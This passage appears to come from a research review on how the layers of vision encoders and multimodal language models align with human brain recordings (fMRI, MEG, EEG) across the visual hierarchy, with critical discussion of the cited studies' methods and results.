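Cichy and colleagues also tested what produced the order. A network of the same design with random weights still matched brain activity, but its layers matched the MEG responses in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.60. Networks trained on noise images, or on photographs with random labels, showed no order in time. Only training on real categories produced the expected sequence. In V1, the random network matched the brain better than the trained one, so a good match with V1 is weak evidence that a network has learned to process images as the brain does.

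### Learning which layer each voxel reads

In a transformer encoder such as CLIP's, researchers can choose which vectors to compare with the brain as well as which layer. Each layer has a vector for every image patch and usually a class token, a vector that collects information from the whole image. A voxel in V1 might match the vector for one patch, and a voxel in the face area might match the class token.

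Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, made all these choices at once. Their method learns three things for each voxel $i$: a position in the image, a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 for the class token as against the patch at that position, and a set of layer weights $\omega_{i,\ell}$ that add up to 1. A feature at one layer has no fixed counterpart at another, so a learned matrix first converts every layer's features to a common format. If $p_{i,\ell}$ is the converted patch vector at the voxel's position and $g_\ell$ the converted class token, the prediction is

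$$v_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \omega_{i,\ell}\big[(1-\alpha_i)\,p_{i,\ell} + \alpha_i\, g_\ell\big], \qquad \hat{y}_i = w_i^{\top} v_i + b_i$$

On the map, each voxel takes the colour of the layer with the largest weight. Its brightness gives the confidence of that choice:

$$s_i = 1 + \frac{\sum_{\ell} \omega_{i,\ell}\log \omega_{i,\ell}}{\log L}$$

A voxel's confidence is 1 if a single layer has all the weight and 0 if all layers share it equally. If four of 12 layers share the weight equally, the confidence is 0.44. Voxels with lower confidence look darker on the map.

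The data came from three participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Yang and colleagues predicted responses to single image presentations and did not divide their scores by a noise ceiling, so the scores look low.

These maps differ in two ways from maps that use a separate regression for each layer. First, the layers are fitted together, so if two neighbouring layers contain the same information, one may receive all the weight and the other may be missing from the map, although it would predict the voxel equally well alone. Second, the method computes its choices for each voxel from the voxel's location in the brain and favours similar choices for nearby voxels. This makes the choices more stable, but it also means that a uniform patch of colour is partly a product of the method.

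### CLIP's order and how other encoders lose it

Yang and colleagues applied the method to encoders that share a general architecture but were trained differently. CLIP learned from images and captions. Another learned to label photographs of objects from ImageNet, a large image collection. SAM learned to outline objects. MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, MoCo v3 learned to recognise altered versions of the same image, and DINOv2 learned through a combination of related techniques. The last three used no labels or text.

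To measure the order, the researchers placed V1 at 0 on a scale, V2 and V3 at 0.33, the occipital place area (a scene region) at 0.66 and the body area EBA at 1. They expressed each voxel's weighted average layer as a depth from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last), then fitted a straight line to depth against position on the scale. A slope of 1 would mean that V1 matched only the first layer and EBA only the last, while a slope of 0 would mean that every region matched the same depth. The table gives the fitted depths at both ends, the slope, and the share of variance explained in the brain responses ($R^2$).

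| Encoder | Depth at V1 | Depth at EBA | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, 1.4 million training images | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.083 |
| CLIP B/32, 14 million | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.117 |
| CLIP B/16, 140 million | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.131 |
| CLIP L/14, 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet classifier, base | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.121 |
| ImageNet classifier, large | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.117 |
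| SAM, base | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.111 |
| SAM, huge | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.120 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.128 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.123 |
| MAE, base | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.128 |
| MAE, huge | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.132 |
| MoCo v3, small | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.126 |
| MoCo v3, large | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.124 |

CLIP had the steepest slope, which increased as the model and its training data grew. In the largest CLIP model, the fitted depths correspond to about layer 9 of 24 for V1 and layer 21 for EBA. In the other families, the largest model had a flatter slope than the smallest. MAE's slope rose from 0.32 to 0.37 in the large version, then fell to 0.20 in the huge one.

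The encoders lost the order in different ways. In the giant DINOv2, the depth at V1 moved up to about layer 31 of 40, so late layers matched even early visual cortex. In the large ImageNet classifier, the depth at EBA moved down. In the huge SAM, the depths of all regions were close to the middle. This may mean that the method could not separate the layers, rather than that middle layers matched best, because a voxel that weights all layers equally also has a depth of 0.5.

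A difference in training data also complicates the contrast between CLIP and the other families. CLIP's training data grew at every step, whereas the other families kept the same data as the model grew. The two smallest CLIP models differ only in data, and the slope rose from 0.11 to 0.32 between them. The step from 140 million to a billion images, which also doubled the number of layers, added only 0.03. More data may therefore explain most of CLIP's improvement. The maps that compare sizes also come from a single participant.

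An encoder can predict the brain well without this order. The huge MAE explained as much variance as the largest CLIP model but had less than half its slope, and larger SAM models predicted better but had lower slopes. Gokce and colleagues likewise found that CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, a newer vision-only model, reach similar predictivity, and networks trained directly on brain data can show no hierarchy.

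### Where the last layer goes

An encoder's last layer depends most directly on the training objective. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP's last layer matched cortex near EBA when results were averaged across three people, and matched both EBA and the face area FFA in one of them. The ImageNet classifier's last layer matched intermediate areas on the side of the brain, and SAM's matched intermediate areas in the ventral pathway and the parietal lobe. The last layers of DINOv2 and MAE matched no region.

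Yang and colleagues suggest that captions require more abstract features than single labels or outlines do, and that reconstructing hidden parts of an image is unlike anything the visual cortex does. The first suggestion fits the result for SAM, because outlining an object requires its shape but not its name. The second may be too strong, because a last layer that predicts the brain well can still be missing from these maps if the layer before it contains the same information.

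In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on photographs of skin lesions, with 50 examples per class. The last layers of CLIP and the ImageNet classifier then matched V1. Classifying lesions relies on low-level features, so the last layer has to supply them. After fine-tuning on satellite photographs instead, CLIP's early layers still matched V1. A layer's match with the brain therefore depends on what the task requires of that layer as well as on its position in the network.

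### DINOv3, a model without language

Comparing CLIP with other encoders cannot isolate the effect of language, because the encoders also differ in data and objective. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by training versions of one vision-only model, DINOv3, from scratch. The versions differed in size, length of training and type of training image.

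Raugel and colleagues used fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG from four people who viewed about 22,500 photographs. For the fMRI data, they fitted a ridge regression for each of 22 layers and correlated the best layer with the distance from V1 in millimetres, across 15 regions from the occipital to the prefrontal lobe. The correlation was 0.38, so distance accounted for about 14% of the variation in the best layer. Early layers tended to match V1 and late layers the prefrontal cortex, with many exceptions. A correlation of 0.38 across 15 points would not be significant, so the reported p-value, below one in a million, must rest on many more measurements, such as single voxels, which are not independent of their neighbours. Distance is also a crude stand-in for the visual hierarchy, as Raugel and colleagues acknowledge.

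The order in time was much clearer, with deeper layers best predicting the MEG signal at later moments. The paper gives the correlation between layer depth and time of best prediction as 0.96 in the main text and 0.84 beside the plot, but the conclusion is the same with either value.

At the start of training, both correlations were negative, meaning that the deepest layers of the random network best predicted early, low-level responses. Cichy and colleagues had found the same reversal in their random convolutional network. During the training of the largest DINOv3, average predictivity reached half its final value after about 2% of the steps, and the spatial order did so after about 4%. V1 and V2 reached half their final predictivity sooner than prefrontal regions did. A briefly trained model may therefore match early visual cortex but not yet match high-level cortex or show a clear order.

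Average predictivity across the brain rose with model size, from 0.096 in the smallest version to 0.107 in one with about 50 times as many parameters. The gain was largest in high-level regions outside visual cortex. The spatial order also improved with size, though less consistently.

This result seems to conflict with the loss of order in large DINOv2 models, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared four groups of visual regions and weighted the layers against one another. Raugel and colleagues scored each layer alone and included prefrontal regions. A model could match V1 with fairly late layers and still show a positive correlation if prefrontal regions matched even later ones. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were also trained differently. Researchers would need to apply both measures to the same models to explain the discrepancy.

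**Image type.** Three models of equal size were each trained on 10 million images of one type: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, but the model trained on ordinary photographs ended up predicting brain activity best, and its layers most clearly followed the order of brain regions. It also predicted V1 better than the other two. All three image sets contain edges, so even the match with early visual cortex depends partly on familiar kinds of scene.

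DINOv3 learned its order without captions, so the order does not require language. Captions might still strengthen it. To test this, researchers would have to train one architecture on the same images with and without captions and compare the layer maps.

### A dip near the end of CLIP

The weights in Yang and colleagues' maps suggest a fairly smooth rise through CLIP's layers. Studies that reconstruct photographs from brain activity show a less even pattern. To choose which of CLIP's 24 image layers to estimate from fMRI, *BrainMCLIP* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used representational similarity analysis to compare each layer with two groups of voxels from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The "low-level" group contained areas V1 to V4, which researchers locate by mapping the visual field, and the "high-level" group contained regions for bodies, faces, places and written words.

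Intermediate layers were similar to both groups of brain areas, and the final layer was more similar to the high-level group. Similarity fell in the layers between them, 21 to 23, especially for high-level areas. Layers from 21 on also differed markedly from layers 11 to 20. Reconstructions were worse with layers 21 to 23 and better with layers 10 to 20 plus layer 24, so Xia and colleagues used the second set.

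The depth of 0.88 for EBA in the largest CLIP model corresponds to layer 21, where the dip begins. Both findings can be correct. The depth is a weighted average, so a voxel with equal weights on layers 18 and 24 would also average 21. It is also possible that a few features become very large in layers 21 to 23, which could dominate a representational similarity analysis, while a regression could give them little weight. Fitting a separate regression to each layer would show whether the dip reflects missing information or only the method.

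The reconstructions also indicate how much information the intermediate layers contain. Xia and colleagues reconstructed images by combining an estimate of the caption with an estimate of either the intermediate layers or the final layer. The pixel correlation between reconstruction and original was 0.166 with the intermediate layers and 0.088 with the final layer. The intermediate layers also scored higher on a measure of content, 94.0% against 90.4%. However, the choice of layer may not explain the whole difference, because the intermediate-layer estimate used voxels from all the visual areas, while the final-layer estimate used only those from high-level regions.

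Another reconstruction study, *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025), used layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the same type of CLIP encoder. In one participant, an earlier set of layers slightly improved low-level detail, and the researchers observed a consistent trade-off between detail and content. The set spanning layers 12 to 24 gave good results on both. Reconstruction tests depend on what an image generator can use as well as on what the brain data predict, so they support a broad division between intermediate and late layers but not the choice of a particular layer.

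### Models that mix images and text

CLIP combines image and text only at the end, while other vision-language models combine them earlier, which changes what their layers represent. *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through FMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with METER, whose image and text branches exchange information, using brain data from 184 people who watched short film clips. The researchers studied small units inside the attention mechanism rather than whole layers, including 9,216 units in CLIP's image encoder. They summarised each branch's activity over time in 128 patterns and located the brain networks that each pattern predicted.

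CLIP's image branch mainly predicted visual areas, and its text branch mainly predicted language areas. In METER, which mixes image and text, the two branches predicted much the same networks. Mixing therefore affects which regions a branch matches. The evidence on depth is weaker. One pair of patterns with opposite effects on the same brain networks came from different depths, but another such pair came from nearly identical depths. Ren and colleagues did not determine the best layer for each visual area.

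An earlier model, BriVL, keeps its two encoders separate, as CLIP does. In *Multimodal foundation models are better simulators of the human brain*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained it on 15 million image-text pairs and tested it on brain recordings from five people watching film clips. They combined each BriVL layer with the same layer of a vision-only transformer. In one participant's map, layer 8 of 12 best predicted V1 to V4, and layer 12 best predicted FFA, EBA and the motion area MT. This is the expected order, but the map includes only layers 4, 8 and 12, and the vision-only model contributed to every prediction.

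Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Visio-Linguistic Brain Encoding*, tested models on BOLD5000, an fMRI dataset of four people who viewed up to 5,254 photographs. In vision-only transformers, lower layers were better at predicting early visual cortex, and higher layers were better at predicting lateral occipital cortex and two place regions. This pattern was nearly absent in two models that process image and text together. VisualBERT predicted the visual areas about equally well at all 12 layers, and LXMERT became slightly worse after layer 7.

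The input to VisualBERT and LXMERT probably explains much of this difference. A separate network first detects objects in the image and passes on a vector for each one, so layer 1 receives information about objects rather than pixels. The complete system could still be hierarchical despite the flat profile across layers, because the detector may have performed the earlier stages.

### Early, intermediate and high-level areas

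The evidence that early visual cortex matches earlier layers than higher regions do is stronger than the evidence that it matches the very first layers. In the 12-layer CLIP model, layer 4 matched V1 most closely. One likely reason is that a V1 voxel responds to an edge whether it is light on dark or dark on light. The encoder's input is a weighted sum of pixels, whose sign flips when the edge is reversed, and the network takes a few layers to produce a feature that ignores the difference. Timing evidence also supports the relative order. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) found that early layers of several convolutional networks strongly predicted scalp recordings (EEG) from 60 to 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. In a convolutional version of CLIP, the predictions weakened towards the last layers. EEG cannot isolate V1, but the first visual responses in the cortex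 fall within this period.

The evidence is weakest for intermediate areas, especially V4. In a classic 2014 study of convolutional networks, Yamins and colleagues found that intermediate layers were highly predictive of V4 and the top layer was highly predictive of inferior temporal cortex, according to *Image-to-Brain Signal Generation for Visual Prosthesis with CLIP Guided Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2025). No study of CLIP-like encoders described here has separated V4 from its neighbours so clearly. Yang and colleagues left it out of their slope, Xia and colleagues grouped it with V1, and in BriVL the same layer best predicted V4 and V1. The evidence is clearer for lateral occipital cortex. In the vision-only transformers that Oota and colleagues tested in 2022, scores for this area rose towards the higher layers, as they did for the place regions. Its best layers may therefore be late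 ones, even though it lies between early and high-level cortex.

In most encoders, late layers match high-level areas best, but often not the last layer. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) tested two versions of I-JEPA, a vision-only model, and found the best match for ventral visual cortex at around layer 24 of 32 in one and layer 31 of 40 in the other. CLIP is unusual because its last layer still matches body and face regions, although the dip at layers 21 to 23 complicates this pattern. The evidence for the place area is weaker, because the slope used to establish CLIP's order ended at the extrastriate body area (EBA), and a single scale cannot represent the two routes in high-level cortex.

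## Layers of the language model: studies with still images

The language-model layers of a multimodal LLM receive an image that the vision encoder has already processed, so they need not repeat the order found in encoders, starting again from V1, and with photographs they apparently do not. Oota and colleagues mapped these layers in three models. In two of them, middle layers best predicted high-level regions and later layers best predicted early visual cortex, which is close to the reverse of the hierarchy hypothesis. In the third, later layers best predicted both. A study with films found the opposite order.

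### Three models and ten instructions

The models were InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS, multimodal LLMs from 2023 trained to follow instructions about pictures. In InstructBLIP, a small transformer called the Q-Former condenses the image encoder's output into a few dozen vectors, which join the text tokens. mPLUG-Owl has a similar step. IDEFICS keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence and feeds them to the language model's layers through cross-attention.

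Each model received every photograph with ten different instructions. One was simply to describe the image, and three were about a narrow fact: the dominant colour, any visible food or the number of animals. The other six were about what was in the image, whether it showed people, what was in the foreground and background, which area showed a natural outdoor scene, what type of environment it was, and how animate and inanimate things interacted.

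Each layer's features were its hidden states averaged over the words of the answer. A separate map for each of the four people, based on 9,000 training and 1,000 test photographs, coloured each voxel according to which of the 33 layers predicted it best.

### The reversed order and the scores behind it

On the maps for InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, late layers are often the best predictors in early visual cortex but rarely in high-level regions. On the maps for mPLUG-Owl, they are often the best in both. Oota and colleagues describe this pattern from the maps' colours and give no scores for individual layers, so the later layers could predict V1 much better than earlier ones or only slightly better. They also did not test whether the distribution of best layers differs between regions.

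They did report scores for whole regions, averaged over people, instructions and layers. The normalised correlation was about 0.8 in place regions and about 0.6 in early visual areas. Squaring these values gives roughly 64% of the variance that the ceiling allows in place regions and 36% in early areas. InstructBLIP scored significantly higher in place, face and body regions than in early areas, but the difference between regions that respond to written words and early areas was not significant (p = 0.14).

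As a baseline, the researchers ran the same models with random weights. The trained models predicted both early and place regions significantly better. The random models came fairly close to ViT-H, a vision-only transformer, in early areas but fell much further behind it in place regions. Cichy and colleagues similarly found that a convolutional network matched V1 better with random weights than after training. Even an untrained network passes on some information about brightness and layout, so a moderate score in early visual cortex requires little learning.

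The trained language models also outscored ViT-H, but averaging scores over layers may have contributed to this. A vision encoder's layers differ greatly from first to last, so many of them predict any given region poorly and lower the encoder's average. Averaging lowers a language model's score less if its layers all contain similar information. The comparison therefore does not show that the best language-model layer predicts V1 better than the best encoder layer.

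The study has no separate score for intermediate areas. Its "early visual" group combines V1, V2 and V3 with V4, which this report counts as intermediate, and none of its other four groups (bodies, faces, places and words) includes lateral occipital cortex as such. V1 to V3 are much larger than V4 and probably account for most of the early group's average of 0.6, so V4 could have a quite different score without visibly changing that average. The maps colour each V4 voxel separately, but the researchers describe only early and higher regions. It remains unclear whether the best layer changes gradually or abruptly between V3 and the face and place areas.

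### Do the language decoders explain the difference?

Oota and colleagues suggest that the maps differ between models because the language decoders (the parts that generate text) differ. However, the decoders are closely related. mPLUG-Owl uses LLaMA-7B, IDEFICS was built from the same model, and InstructBLIP uses Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B with further training on conversations. If the original decoder determined the map, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS should have the most similar maps, but the IDEFICS map differs from the mPLUG-Owl map and agrees with the InstructBLIP map.

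A weaker form of the explanation could still be right, because the later multimodal training may have changed the decoders in different ways. How the image enters the language model does not predict which models have similar maps either. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl both condense the image and add it to the sequence, yet their maps differ.

The suggestion also addresses only why the models differ from one another, not why V1 matches later layers than the place area does in two of them. The researchers point out that middle layers of text-only language models often match the brain best, but the classic evidence for this comes from language regions. This pattern may help explain why middle layers best match high-level visual cortex, but not why late layers best match V1.

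### What generated words carry about a picture

The read-out is a more likely cause of the reversed order. At the embedding layer, the words of an answer such as "a dog running on a beach" can help predict a V1 voxel only because beach photographs tend to have a bright, smooth upper half and a horizontal line across the middle. The words don't specify where the dog is or which way its legs slant.

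In higher layers, attention can add visual detail from the image. If this detail builds up slowly, later layers will predict V1 better than earlier ones. High-level regions may need little more than information about what kinds of things are in the picture, which the middle layers could already contain. The last layers then prepare the next word, and some of that information may become harder to read out. This would produce the reversed order, with V1 best predicted by later layers than high-level regions are, even though nothing in V1 resembles a late stage of language processing.

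Some of the study's other results fit this account. Oota and colleagues also gave captions written by people to LLaMA-2-7B, a text-only language model. Its scores were close to those of ViT-H in both early visual cortex and high-level regions. Text alone can therefore produce a respectable average score in early visual cortex, presumably through associations like the one between beaches and horizons. InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS scored higher, possibly because the hidden states of their words also contain information from the image.

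The effect of the instructions is harder to interpret. The researchers made a second kind of map, which colours each voxel by the instruction that gave the best prediction. On InstructBLIP's map, the request for a description gave the best predictions in the body, face and place areas. The colour question gave the best predictions in early visual regions for InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, and marginally for IDEFICS. The researchers conclude that the models capture the low-level colour information that early visual areas process.

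But in a comparison of only the questions about food, animals and people for InstructBLIP, those about food and the number of animals gave better predictions in early visual areas, although neither is about a low-level property. Like the colour question, both can be answered briefly. The content of a long description may dominate an average over its words, so an average over a short answer may retain more of the image. Comparing long and short answers to the same question would test this explanation.

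To see how much two instructions have in common, the researchers fitted a third regression with the features from both. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the normalised scores for each instruction alone and $r_{AB}$ is the score for the two combined, the shared part is

$$S_{AB} = r_A + r_B - r_{AB}$$

and the part unique to $A$ is $r_{AB} - r_B$. For InstructBLIP, the shared part ranged from 0.289, for the colour and food questions, to 0.446, for the description and "What is in this image?". It was larger in high-level regions than in early visual cortex.

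These numbers probably overstate the overlap, because the scores are correlations, which do not add up as variances do. If two unrelated sets of features each explain a quarter of a voxel's variance, each has a correlation of 0.5. Together they explain half the variance, which is a correlation of 0.71. The formula then gives a shared part of 0.29, about the lowest value the study reports, even though the two sets share nothing.

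The colour question had a larger unique part than the description in early visual cortex. The difference between the two unique parts is $r_A - r_B$, so this result means only that the colour answers alone predicted early visual cortex better than the descriptions did. It is not separate evidence that the model has specific colour information. But if the score in early visual cortex depends on the instruction, the best layer there in the layer maps may depend on it too.

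In one control experiment, InstructBLIP received photographs with an empty instruction. It predicted visual cortex about as well as CLIP, but less well than it did with a real instruction. In another, it received an instruction with an empty image and did worse than the random-weight baseline. This result was almost inevitable, because the same instruction without a picture gives the model the same input every time, and constant features cannot predict how brain responses vary. Neither experiment shows which layers contain the visual detail.

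Another possible explanation is feedback in the brain. Early visual cortex receives feedback from higher areas, and fMRI sums activity over several seconds, so V1 voxels may carry some information about the content of a scene. Richter, Kietzmann and de Lange found responses in early visual cortex that reflected unexpected high-level features. Late layers could be predicting this part of the signal. But feedback from high-level regions should favour the layers that best predict those regions, which are the middle layers in InstructBLIP and IDEFICS.

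A direct test would repeat the mapping in the same models using the hidden states of the image tokens, kept in order. If the first language-model layers then predicted V1 best, the reversed order would be a product of reading out the answer. If late layers still predicted V1 best, the cause would lie in the models themselves. IDEFICS would need a different test because its sequence has no image tokens.

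### What each layer adds

A hidden state is a running total, so a high score at layer 25 does not mean that layer 25 computed anything relevant. Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(u_\ell)$$

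The terms $h_{\ell-1}$ and $u_\ell$ on the right are the residual connections, which carry everything from earlier layers forward. Whatever layer 10 adds is still part of the sum at layer 25, unless a later layer cancels it.

*Dissecting the Neuro-Cognitive Dynamics of Vision-Language Models* compared the attention and feed-forward outputs of 17 vision-language models with fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The method keeps or removes the residual connections so that each output can be scored separately. Both outputs at first matched visual cortex better with depth. In the deep layers, attention outputs continued to match it well, while feed-forward outputs matched it less and less. The paper interprets this as a shift of the feed-forward networks towards the model's task, which in a generative model is to predict the next token.

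This fits the idea that words acquire visual information through attention and that late layers also prepare the output. It could also explain why studies disagree about late layers. Late hidden states contain both attention outputs, which match the brain, and feed-forward outputs, which match it poorly, and the balance may vary between models. For example, attention outputs might make up more of the late hidden states in mPLUG-Owl than in InstructBLIP. This is speculation, because the finding concerns visual cortex as a whole and does not separate V1 from the place area.

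The study also found that instruction-tuned generative models matched visual cortex significantly better than contrastive models such as CLIP. In the still-image study, the three multimodal LLMs were only about equal to CLIP, but that comparison used CLIP's text encoder with captions written by people.

### Late layers in high-level regions

Middle layers are not always best for high-level visual cortex. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI data from 16 people who thought about the meaning of 180 words, such as "bird", "dinner" and "argument". In one condition, each word appeared with six different pictures, one at a time. The researchers averaged the brain responses and the model's hidden states across the six pictures, then compared them using representational similarity analysis.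 Their "visual network" included the face, body and place areas and lateral occipital cortex, but not V1 to V3, so the results don't cover early visual cortex.

The table gives the correlation with the visual network at six depths of two generative models, LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2. They are built on the text-only language models Llama3 and Mistral, which received only the word. Layer 1 is the embedding layer.

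| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 | Layer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Llama3 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

LLaVA-NeXT's match to high-level visual cortex has a lower peak around layer 10 and a higher one in the last three layers, with almost no match around layer 20. IDEFICS2 matches it best at layer 27, although layers 23 to 28 do not differ significantly. Both models therefore match best in late layers, like mPLUG-Owl and unlike InstructBLIP and the original IDEFICS. IDEFICS2 is not a direct test of the original IDEFICS because it has a different language model.

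When Bavaresco and colleagues gave the models only the words, without the pictures, the match with the visual network dropped sharply for LLaVA-NeXT but hardly changed for IDEFICS2. The late layers of IDEFICS2 therefore seem to match this network because they encode the meaning of the word. People who see a picture of a bird and think about birds will have related activity in the same regions, and this kind of analysis cannot separate activity due to seeing the picture from activity due to thinking about birds.

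Two older joint encoders, which combine images and text but don't generate answers, did much better than the generative models. VisualBERT reached 0.48 and LXMERT 0.29, compared with 0.17 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.13 for IDEFICS2. The researchers suggest that training a model to predict the next word makes its representations of individual words less expressive.

The layer scores suggest another reason why joint encoders scored higher than generative models. VisualBERT scored highest at layer 1, before any transformer layer had processed the input, and its score fell to 0.36 by layer 13. BERT, the text-only model it is based on, scored −0.01 at layer 1. VisualBERT's advantage therefore probably comes from the separate object detector that supplies its image vectors. In a generative model, a word's hidden state contains no information about the image until attention adds it. The gap between the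 two kinds of model may therefore partly reflect how directly the read-out includes the image, and it does not establish that joint encoders process images more as the brain does.

### LLaVA and BLIP at three depths

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that intermediate layers generally match the brain better than final ones. Most of their evidence comes from language models and language regions. For vision, they cite the still-image study and a comparison in which LLaVA's final layers matched the brain best overall, while BLIP's matched visual areas less well. That comparison, if it holds, is evidence against their general conclusion.

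The comparison comes from Han, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of modality and training objective on representational alignment*. They used 102 silent, three-second video clips instead of photographs, and ten people watched each clip ten times. The clips are closer to photographs than to feature films, since they have no dialogue or plot. The researchers applied representational similarity analysis to 20 brain regions, treating V1, V2, V3, V4 and lateral occipital cortex separately. They tested only an early, a middle and a final layer of each model: layers 7, 13 and 28 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and layers 6, 11 and 24 of BLIP-L, an image-captioning model.

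BLIP-L matched early visual areas better at its middle layer than at its early or final layer. ViViT-B, a video model without language, matched V1 and V2 better than the other five models at the early and middle depths, but its match also dropped at the final depth. At that depth, LLaVA-OneVision had the best match in all regions. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that training to predict the next word helps a model retain visual detail up to its last layers.

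LLaVA-OneVision was the best model at the final depth, but possibly only because the other models' scores dropped there. The result therefore does not show that its final layer was its best, or that late layers predict V1 best in LLaVA-OneVision, as they seemed to in mPLUG-Owl.

The final layers are also in different parts of the models. LLaVA-OneVision's language model has 28 layers, so layer 28 is its last. BLIP-L has a vision encoder with 24 layers and a text decoder with only 12, so its layer 24 must belong to the encoder. BLIP-L's drop in early visual areas therefore occurs in the encoder, and it resembles the pattern in CLIP, where late layers match high-level cortex better than V1. BLIP-L also processed 32 frames from each clip one by one, and the researchers averaged the results, whereas LLaVA-OneVision received all 32 together. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot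 isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Timing from EEG

EEG can show when a layer matches the brain, which fMRI is too slow to do. Xiao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?*, compared 29 multimodal LLMs and three vision-only transformers with EEG from ten people who saw thousands of pictures of objects in rapid succession. They used ridge regression to predict the EEG from each layer in 100-millisecond windows. The best predictions came from layers 8 to 16, for the period 100 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

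Layers 8 to 16 may not be language-model layers. The researchers averaged the image tokens from the vision encoder's final layer for their main scores, and they do not say that the layer-by-layer features came from anywhere else. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-v1.5 both scored 0.2102, which confirms that the main results concern the encoder, because the two versions share a CLIP encoder but have language models of different sizes. If the layer analysis also used the encoder, these layers would be the middle of a 24-layer network, and the result would belong with the evidence on encoders. It would also be a poor match for the still-image study's "middle layers", which come after the whole encoder.

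It also limits the study's conclusion that a model's architecture matters more than its size for the match with EEG, because much of the difference in size between the models lies in their language models, which the scores don't include.

One experiment did include features that combine image and text. For Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder alone reached a correlation of 0.232 and the combined features 0.233, so the language model added almost nothing. The combined score was the same to three decimals whether the prompt asked for a description, was empty, consisted of five random words or contained a caption. Identical scores would make sense if the features came from image tokens placed before the prompt, because later tokens cannot affect them. But a black image with a caption reached 0.171, which is possible only if the caption affected the features. These results are hard to reconcile, so the experiment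 is weak evidence about what the language model contributes.

The EEG results also provide little evidence about which layer best predicts each brain region, because each electrode picks up signals from a wide area. Xiao and colleagues could only group the electrodes into occipital, parietal, central and frontal ones, and the occipital group had the highest correlations. Occipital electrodes record V1, V4 and lateral occipital cortex together, and signals from the face and place areas, on the underside of the brain, reach the scalp weakly and mixed with others. Timing does not separate the regions either, because early and high-level areas are all active at some point between 100 and 300 milliseconds. A middle layer could predict the EEG well in this period because it matches V1 well, matches the face area well, or matches both moderately.

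## Layers of the language model: studies with films and video games

The order of best layers seems to fit the hierarchy hypothesis much better with films than with photographs. In the film study by Oota and colleagues, lower language-model layers best predicted early visual cortex, and middle to deep layers best predicted object and place regions. With photographs, several of the same researchers had found that late layers best predicted early visual cortex. Like the film study, a study of people playing video games found that early layers best predicted visual areas, but its correlations were very low.

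### Four people, six models and 13 instructions

The film study used recordings from four Courtois NeuroMod participants. It fitted its regressions to 11,017 brain images and tested them on 2,013 brain images recorded during *Life*, averaged over its two viewings. Judging by its size, the training set probably consisted of *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street*. A layer therefore scored well only if its relation to brain activity carried over from a thriller and a film about stockbrokers to a nature documentary.

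Oota and colleagues tested six multimodal LLMs that accept video and follow instructions: InstructBLIPVideo, Video-LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen2.5-VL, VideoChat-R1 and LLaVA-OneVision. Each model received the clips with 13 different instructions. Some were about what was visible, such as the main objects or the place, and others were about the story, such as its central conflict, a character's motives or the effect of an early event on later ones. As in the still-image study, each layer's features were its hidden states averaged over the words of the answer.

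A short clip rarely contains enough information to answer a question about the whole story, so a model's answer may be made up. For a scene with two people at a bar, one model's answer identified the film as *The Hangover*, which the participants never watched. The model's features reflect an invented plot just as they would a correct description.

### From sensory areas to language regions

The map for Qwen2.5-VL-7B covers 29 layers. Early visual cortex and early auditory cortex matched lower layers best. Lateral occipital cortex and the place area matched middle to deep layers best, as did two regions outside visual cortex, the superior temporal sulcus and the angular gyrus. Language regions such as the inferior frontal gyrus and the anterior temporal lobe matched the deepest layers best. Oota and colleagues list the angular gyrus in both the middle-to-deep group and the deepest group,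 so the two groups overlap.

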